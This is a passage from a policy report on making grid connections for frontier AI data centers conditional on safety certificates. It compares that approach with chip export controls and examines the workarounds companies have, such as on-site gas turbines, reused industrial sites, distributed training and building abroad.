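| Months 36 to 54 | Opens another hall every six months | Extends the certificate to each hall | Supplies another 200 MW each time |
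| Every year after that | Reports changes in chips, tenants and generators | Audits the site and renews the certificate | Checks that the certificate is valid |

The utility would see only the site's address, the number of megawatts covered and the expiration date on the certificate. It would have no reason to read the security plan or decide whether a model was safe. The law would protect the utility from lawsuits when it relied on the certificate in good faith.

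Most of the review would not delay the company, because it would take place while the utility studied the grid and builders put up the halls. The risk of delay comes at month 30. If the chips are installed and the regulator is late, the company loses about $150 million a month for each 200 MW hall left waiting, based on the earlier estimate of $9 billion a year for a gigawatt. The regulator therefore needs a firm deadline, such as 30 days after the company reports that a hall is ready.

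The same $150 million a month gives the regulator leverage over the company. If inspectors found, before the second hall opened, that the company had ignored its security plan, the regulator could withhold that hall's certificate until the company fixed the problem, while letting the first hall keep running. Opening the site in stages would give the regulator five chances to use this penalty instead of one.

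After month 54 the regulator would need penalties other than disconnection. Nobody would believe a threat to disconnect a gigawatt site over a late report, because the penalty would be so extreme. The New York Power Authority has usually avoided taking power even from much smaller customers that missed their commitments.

Fines would be more credible if they were large enough. At half the quoted rental price for B200 chips, a 1 GW site earns about $46 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would take only about 2 percent of its revenue. A company that expected a valuable model from its current training run might pay the fine and keep training. For serious violations, the law would need much larger fines or personal penalties for executives.

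The certificate would also have to specify the chips. If the company replaced equipment like Abilene's with the kind planned for New Mexico, the same gigawatt would support about 2.3 times as much computing. The utility would not notice, because the site's power use would stay the same. Requiring a new certificate for any major chip replacement would give the regulator another chance to set conditions every three to seven years.

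Utilities wouldn't need AI expertise under this scheme, but the regulator would have to hire people who have it. Fifty inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of what the site costs to own and run. A fee could easily cover that. Finding 50 qualified people would probably be harder, since AI companies want to hire them too.

A certificate also can't prove that every model at the site is safe. The regulator could verify who was using the chips, how well those users protected the models and whether the switches worked. Separate AI rules would have to specify which models need testing and what happens if one fails. Withholding power would then be a backup penalty for a developer that ignored those rules.

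### Tenants and their secrets

The owner of a data center may not know what its tenants are doing, and often promises not to look. It does know how many megawatts each tenant has leased, but a tenant could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days with less than 4 MW.

The law could therefore put the main duty on tenants. The owner would give the regulator a list of everyone leasing more than about 3 MW, and each tenant on the list would file its own confidential statement. Leases would have to allow inspections, and the owner could not supply a tenant that refused to register. Biden's order allowed one company to own a site and another to operate it, but required only those two to sign the evaluation memorandum, so a developer that rented computing there might not have signed anything.

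Some tenants will be cloud companies with thousands of customers. Their billing records would show who had rented many chips for a long time, which is enough to identify a possible training run without reading anyone's data. A developer could still avoid notice by splitting its work across several clouds and renting through unfamiliar companies. To catch this, the regulator would need to combine records from many sites and find out who owned each customer.

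### Limiting political abuse

An official who can withhold a gigawatt of electricity from an AI company can use that leverage for purposes unrelated to safety, such as favoring a friendly developer, punishing a critic or demanding the names of a chatbot's users. Biden's order combined safety terms with a duty to offer models to the government for national security work. A company that objected to military use could have lost its site even if its models were safe.

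A law could limit the regulator's discretion by listing the conditions in full and banning any others. The regulator would have to give written reasons for refusing a certificate, and the company could appeal to a court. British Columbia's data center competition is a poor model for this because BC Hydro can reject an applicant without giving reasons. The law should also keep users' conversations and personal data out of the regulator's files.

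These protections would slow officials down in an emergency. One compromise would let a named authority cut power immediately but require it to restore power after 72 hours unless a judge extended the order. The authority would have to record its evidence and publish as much as it safely could. Where courts can't restrain the government, such safeguards would offer little protection, and a power certificate might do more harm than good.

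### Cutting power without hitting a hospital

Frontier AI may share a building with computing for hospitals, banks or telephone networks, which a full shutdown would also interrupt. A developer could therefore protect itself by placing a hospital's records beside its training chips, which would make officials reluctant to shut the building down.

The certificate could prevent this by requiring separate electrical circuits for each hall and keeping essential services out of the halls used for frontier AI. The regulator could then order the company to shut down one 200 MW hall and leave the others running. This separation would be difficult to add to an existing building, so it belongs in the design the company submits at month 6.

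Suddenly disconnecting a large site could also disturb the grid. At the Southwest Power Pool's limit of 20 MW a minute, the site's operator would need 10 minutes to shut down one hall safely. In most cases the operator should therefore stop the AI work first, preserve records for investigators and then reduce the power gradually. If the operator refused or had lost control of its computers, staff or the utility could cut the power at once and accept some disruption to the grid.

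A shutdown order would have to cover backup batteries and generators, which normally start automatically when the grid supply fails. Inspectors could test the shutdown every year by switching off one data hall for an hour. Each test would cost the company about $400,000 in lost revenue, plus the cost of restarting its work.

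## Alternatives to a refused grid connection, and the comparison with chip controls

A company that can't get a grid connection for an AI data center can generate its own power, take over a site that already has a connection, accept interruptible service, spread its computing over several smaller sites, or build abroad. All of these take time and most need another official permission, so a refusal usually delays an AI project without stopping it. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than electricity, and controls on them can still apply when a company builds abroad.

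| Alternative | Extra cost | Wait | Scale | Permission still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | $5 to $75 more per MWh | One to two years, longer for large turbines | Hundreds of megawatts now, gigawatts planned | Air permit, gas pipeline, zoning |
| Existing industrial site | Purchase price, plus a new building and cooling | Construction time only, if the connection transfers | Up to about 700 MW | Utility's consent, sometimes rezoning |
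| Interruptible service | Usually under 1 percent of annual output | Avoids waiting for some grid upgrades | Up to a gigawatt or more | A normal connection agreement |
| Several smaller sites | Fiber links and some lost efficiency | That of the slowest essential site | Proven for small models, in use at large companies | A connection and zoning for each site |
| Building abroad | Depends on the country | About two to three and a half years | Gigawatts planned | Host's approval and, for many countries, a US chip license |

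### On-site generation

Most companies that generate their own power burn natural gas in turbines or large engines. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts the cost of on-site power at $100 to $165 per MWh, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. For a site like Epoch AI's 1 GW model, which uses 7.1 million MWh a year, the difference is $36 million to $530 million a year. Even at the highest figure, three years of on-site power would add $1.6 billion, less than the lowest earlier estimate of the cost of a year's delay. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* reaches a similar result, finding that the extra cost of an expensive on-site plant is about 2 to 6 percent of companies' disclosed revenue.

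In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay cost the American site $543 million, while doubling the price of its turbines cost $168 million. They estimate that an American company can usually get an on-site plant in one to two years, and that the data center can then start running at least a year sooner than if it waited for the grid.

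The largest turbines now take much longer to arrive. GE Vernova (2026), one of the main manufacturers, had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract in mid-2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and shipped only 3 GW in that quarter. About half of the 116 GW is reservations for production slots that customers have not yet turned into full orders. In its second-quarter results, the company planned to raise output to an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At those rates, the turbines already under contract would occupy its factories until around the end of 2030. That fits with the report in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) that the company is taking reservations for 2031.

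Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In November, its executives thought high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Companies that need power quickly buy smaller generators, which arrive sooner. Rabobank gives lead times of about 90 days for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and three to seven years for the heaviest turbines. Small generators suit a site of a few hundred megawatts, but a gigawatt site would need dozens, plus spares to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that on-site gas will work well at that scale. They expect most companies to switch to the grid when they can, because grid power is cheaper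 in the long run.

Companies have ordered far more on-site power than they have running. In March, the research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). By September, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, 2026). The energy research firm Cleanview expects only 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026. The total would reach 13 GW a year later if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but Cleanview thinks delays could hold it to 5 GW.

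Governments cause some of those delays. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Cleanview expects the project to miss its target date. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing in nine stages, seven of which need the plant. If the stages are equal in value, about $13.5 billion depends on that permit.

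Pipelines and air permits give a state some control over sites that avoid the grid, especially where the company can't easily truck in fuel or move the plant. The state would still need a new law to use that control to impose conditions on AI, and companies can build in a state with looser rules. SemiAnalysis' *US grid constraints* describes developers planning campuses of more than 5 GW in Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get.

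### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest in running a frontier data center on temporary gas turbines. In 2024 it turned a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into its first Colossus data center in about four months. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in turbines on trailers. By April 2025, environmental groups had counted as many as 35 turbines there. The county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 in July, about a year after the site started operating.

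For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the plant's turbines would not need permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. xAI started installing them the following month. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, which could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

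On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown ruled that the plant is not a "mobile source" under the federal rules and that the state's advice to xAI did not bind the court. The same court had already rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit. Brown's ruling does not shut the turbines down.

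The penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, xAI would owe about $3.4 million a day. At half the quoted B200 rent, 495 MW would power computing worth roughly $20 million a day. A company could rationally run the turbines and pay the fine later, especially if it expected a long lawsuit and a smaller final penalty.

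The dispute also shows that permit enforcement can be slow. About 14 months passed between the first installations and the October ruling, long enough for four consecutive 90-day training runs. The public record was also incomplete. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites emails from regulators showing that xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits for Colossus 2. An AI regulator that relied on air permits to find large sites would have missed these turbines, although a plant of that size is visible from the air.

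### Taking over a connected site

Buying an old industrial site can be quicker than building a power plant because the lines and substation already exist. In early 2026 the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf bought Century Aluminum's closed smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, which has about 480 MW of grid capacity. Century had shut it in 2022, when power prices soared. TeraWulf paid $200 million and gave Century a small stake in the planned data center. Excluding the stake, that is about $420,000 per megawatt, or 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates an AI site costs to build. A company facing a year's delay could afford to pay several times as much.

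Alcoa stopped making aluminum at its smelter in Rockdale, Texas, in 2008, and a Bitcoin mine later moved onto the site to use its power lines. The mine's owner, Riot Platforms, has 700 MW of grid capacity there. In January 2026 it bought the land and leased the first 25 MW to the chip company AMD for a data center. Riot can keep mining with the rest until it finds tenants. If it left that capacity unused, the utility might have a reason to take it back.

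An owner who converts a crypto mine for AI saves money on the substation but will probably have to build new halls, with liquid cooling, batteries and fast fiber links. The mine's power contract may also allow interruptions that an AI customer won't accept, in which case the owner needs backup generators and an air permit for them.

Crypto mines could provide several gigawatts at most. On the earlier estimates, Bitcoin mining worldwide uses 12 to 20 GW. If the United States still had its early 2022 share of about 38 percent, American mines would use 4.6 to 7.6 GW, somewhat more than the computing equipment at the five largest AI sites. Many of these mines are small or far from good fiber networks, and developers have already taken some of the best.

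A developer who is refused a new grid connection can reuse an existing site's connection only if the rules let it transfer to a new use, which British Columbia's no longer do. Elsewhere, a limit on new connections may mainly raise the price of existing ones. The government would then have some influence over the timing of AI projects but none over their safety, because a power contract written for a smelter would include no conditions on AI.

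### Accepting interruptible service

A region with no room for more firm service can often still take interruptible customers. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study, estimated that American power systems could accommodate 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25 percent. The study did not account for limits on individual power lines, so some places could take much less. At half the quoted B200 rent, losing 0.25 percent of a year's output would cost a 1 GW site about $42 million, much less than it would lose from even a few months' delay.

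The company can cover the interruptions with batteries or generators, or postpone some of its computing. These measures help it get through a shortage, but they don't reduce the size of the grid connection by much. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, calculated the smallest connection a data center would need if it spent a fixed budget on solar panels and batteries. With $100 million, a site with nearly constant demand could reduce its connection by about 6 percent, and a site whose demand varied more over the day could reduce it by 13.3 percent. With $10 million, the reduction was under 5 percent even when the site could postpone 5 percent of its work by an hour.

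The government keeps more influence over a company that accepts interruptible service than over one that chooses any other alternative. The site is still on the grid, the utility still knows roughly how much power it uses, and the contract already gives someone the right to cut its supply. A government could offer firm service to safety-certified sites and leave others on interruptible terms, but this would be a weak incentive because interruptions cost little.

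### Spreading training over several sites

A developer that can't get a gigawatt in one place might get 100 MW in ten places. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, so slow links between sites would leave them waiting. Suppose that two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and send one 16-bit number for each parameter:

10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 16 terabits

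If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they need a link that carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. If they exchange updates only every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, they need an average of 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry.

In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine the changes. The copies drift apart between these exchanges, which could make the final model worse. The company's 2025 study *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* tested models of up to 10 billion parameters. Any disadvantage shrank as the models grew, and well-tuned versions sometimes beat ordinary training. The result is encouraging for developers, but frontier models are much larger, so it doesn't settle what they would lose at full scale.

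Training over the public internet has also become practical for medium-sized models. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83 percent of the time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the computers were in the United States. A more recent model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/200 of a run of 10²⁶ operations.

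The largest companies have private fiber, so their data centers can communicate much more often. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, and Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Reinforcement learning is even easier to split across sites, because a remote site can generate attempts at a task and send back only the text and scores.

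Distributed training matters most where power thresholds are low. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations on Abilene's chips would need 34 MW. Split equally among four sites, that is 8.5 MW each, below British Columbia's 10 MW threshold. With seven sites, each would need less than Québec's 5 MW threshold. If distribution made the run 20 percent less efficient, it would need about 43 MW in total, and nine sites would be enough to keep each one below Québec's threshold. A regulator could prevent this by counting all of a company's sites together, but only if the company had to disclose them and the regulator could check who was renting each one.

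Splitting the work makes less difference for a gigawatt run, because ten sites of 100 MW would each still exceed the large-load thresholds in Texas, PJM and SPP. The developer would mostly gain speed, since ten moderate connections in different places may be available sooner than a single gigawatt connection. But it would need land, staff, cooling and security at each site, and a thief would have more places to attack.

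### Building abroad

Most frontier computing is still in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that as of 2025 the country hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, while China had 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana.

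An American company refused power in one state will therefore probably look first at another. CSIS found that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no large data centers, had recently attracted projects of several gigawatts. Moving abroad becomes more attractive if the whole country is slow. In the Carnegie model, projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the fastest country, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures average on-site and grid-connected projects and leave out early planning, so a particular company could wait much longer.

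The model also gives a rough limit on what the United States could demand by itself. The United States ranks second of the ten countries in the value of a new data center, behind the UAE. An extra year's delay would reduce the value of an American site by about 5.5 percent and drop the country to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A safety condition that reduced the value by the same amount would presumably have the same effect. A cheaper condition, such as an annual inspection, would barely change the ranking.

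### What the Gulf offers, and what Washington controls

Gulf governments can offer AI companies money, energy and speed. The UAE can direct its state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first major project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data center that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has announced a 500 MW data center with xAI.

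The war between the United States and Iran has since made the region riskier. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data center, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance rose to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage, 19 times its previous price. If the war delayed projects by six months, their model would put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. A longer war that delayed them by a year would put it 7.8 percent behind and in sixth place. These figures are illustrative because good data on the war's effects is scarce.

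The Gulf is also constrained by its access to chips. US export rules require a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, even when an American company will operate them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kW per chip, including the surrounding equipment, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 MW, while a 1 GW site needs around 500,000 chips. Even if Abu Dhabi built the power supply for its entire 5 GW campus, it would need many more chip approvals to use that power.

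These approvals also affect investment in the United States. As part of the 2025 agreement, the UAE committed to fund American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The US government used chips to obtain terms that an electricity regulator in Texas or Ohio could never have demanded from a foreign state. Those terms mainly covered investment and keeping chips away from China. The government could also have asked for independent tests of the models, but a government unwilling to require such tests at home would have trouble explaining why another country should accept them.

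### A leakage calculation

If a government refuses 1 GW, the effect on AI depends on how much of the project moves and how late it arrives. Over a period of *T* years, the computing capacity lost is

lost capacity = 1 GW × [(1 − *L*) × *T* + *L* × *d*]

where *L* is the share that moves elsewhere and *d* is the delay in years. The result is in gigawatt-years, the use of one gigawatt of capacity for a year. The first part counts the capacity that nobody ever builds, and the second counts the time lost on the rest.

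Oversight depends on where the capacity goes. If a share *q* of it moves to places with comparable AI rules, then *L* × (1 − *q*) ends up outside such rules. The following cases use a five-year period, about the useful life of the chips. The shares and delays are assumptions, chosen to show how the result varies with them.

| Who refuses 1 GW | Moves elsewhere | Delay | Never built | Lost over five years | Under comparable rules | Outside comparable rules |
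|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US state | 95% | 6 months | 0.05 GW | 0.7 GW-years | None | 0.95 GW |
| One country | 80% | 1 year | 0.2 GW | 1.8 GW-years | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Several major host countries | 40% | 2 years | 0.6 GW | 3.8 GW-years | 0.2 GW | 0.2 GW |

The project would provide 5 GW-years without a refusal. A refusal by one state alone reduces that by about 15 percent, and a joint refusal by a group of major hosts reduces it by about three-quarters. A state that refuses also gives up any chance to inspect the site. If it instead approved the project with conditions the company could tolerate, its rules would cover the whole gigawatt and the world would lose no capacity. Refusal therefore makes sense mainly for a government that wants to slow AI or save electricity, and conditional access is better for one that wants to see what companies are doing.

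The real loss could be smaller than the formula's estimate. When chips are scarcer than power, another company will buy the chips that the refused project would have used, even if the project never moves, so worldwide computing would fall very little. CSIS found the opposite situation in 2025, when large cloud companies had more chips than they could power. A refusal reduces worldwide computing most when power is short everywhere at once.

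The loss could also be larger, because a project that moves has to compete for power at its destination. If a one-gigawatt project from Ohio joins the queue in Texas, another project there may have to wait. The effect on the industry would then be larger than the Ohio project's own delay. But if Texas built extra power plants because the project arrived, those plants would supply some of the power it needed.

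### How electricity compares with chips

| | Electricity | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Every country generates it, though a few firms make most large turbines | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and another makes most of the chips |
| Substitutes | Gas, solar with batteries, old industrial sites, more efficient chips | Older chips and weaker domestic ones |
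| Visibility | Large sites are obvious, small ones are not | Easy to count at the factory, hard to trace after resale |
| Speed of effect | Minutes at a running site, months or years for a new one | Months or years, because existing chips keep working |
| Reach | Usually ends at the border | Covers many foreign-made chips that use American technology |

Electricity rules and chip controls differ most in their effect on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, but expect its production of AI chips to be only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. An American electricity rule would not limit Chinese AI, while a chip restriction applies to the input that China lacks. Chinese developers can use more power to run less efficient chips, but only if they can obtain them.

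A shortage of power is also easier to work around than a shortage of chips, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. A company with little power can still train a model if it has new chips, but it can't make up for a lack of chips with more power.

Gas turbines are closer to a bottleneck like chips, since GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large ones. Governments could in theory restrict turbine sales to data centers. But these turbines also power hospitals and homes, and a company denied them could use engines, fuel cells or batteries instead. The restriction would probably harm the public more than it slowed AI.

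One clear advantage of controlling electricity rather than chips is that a government can cut off a site that is already running. Export controls usually take effect before a chip is transferred. Afterwards, the seller may be unable to locate it or switch it off. A foreign developer can also avoid the export altogether by renting chips in a permitted country. A data center disconnected from the grid stops when its batteries and generator fuel run out, whoever owns the chips.

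Chip controls also depend on politics. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A power rule could be just as easy to reverse, but a president could not easily reverse the rules of every state government and utility at once.

### Would power controls send AI to less careful hosts?

Companies that leave because of safety rules will tend to choose places with weaker ones, so a careful government may lose influence over AI without reducing its risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a version of this argument about authoritarian governments. They warn that AI development led by such governments would carry a higher risk of catastrophe, because these governments would be more likely to suppress dissent and conceal failures. They compare this with the secrecy that contributed to the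 Chernobyl disaster.

The argument that a rule will push companies to build elsewhere is strongest when the rule is expensive and only one place has it. Singapore's limits on data centers helped neighboring Johor's industry grow, and after China banned cryptocurrency mining, miners moved machines to Kazakhstan. AI companies have even more money to spend on moving. A government that loses a frontier site also loses access to the people there who could have told it what the company was doing.

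A company refused a grid connection could move to a less careful country, but that country may have no power to spare for a year or more. Even moving to the UAE would take almost two years. The company therefore has reason to accept conditions that are less burdensome than the wait. The delay is also useful in itself if researchers and officials use it to write rules or learn to test models. It has little value if they don't, or if the developer trains the same model at an existing site.

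Joint rules among host countries would make moving less attractive. They may need only a few participants, since the United States and China together hosted almost 90 percent of advanced AI clusters in 2025. An agreement between those two would cover most of the world's frontier computing but would be very hard to negotiate and verify. A group of democracies would be easier to assemble. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want such a group to share standards for transparency and incident reporting, and to approve each other's projects faster. Their main aim is to keep AI development in democratic countries, but the same group could offer fast grid connections only to companies that met its safety terms.

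Each member would be tempted to weaken its rules to win a project. In the Carnegie model, the UAE's advantage over the United States is only 3.5 percent of a site's value, so a small concession could decide where a company builds. Faster approval for everyone who complied would help keep members in the group, because a country that left would lose it. This works only if members can deliver power faster, which Germany and Britain currently can't.

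The United States could also pair power rules with chip controls by making an export license depend on the foreign data center accepting the same inspections, security measures and shutdown tests as a comparable site at home. A developer that moved from Texas to Abu Dhabi would then face the same requirements. The November 2025 licenses already came with security and reporting requirements, so Washington would be extending an existing practice. Washington would need inspectors who could visit the site, because the buyer's promises would be hard to check from abroad.

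Pairing grid restrictions with chip export controls would not affect a company that moved between American states, since it would not be exporting chips. The pairing would also become less effective as other countries learned to make competitive chips. For the next few years, though, a project that leaves the United States with advanced American chips has to go somewhere the US government approves, so relocation abroad is easier to limit than relocation from Ohio to Texas.
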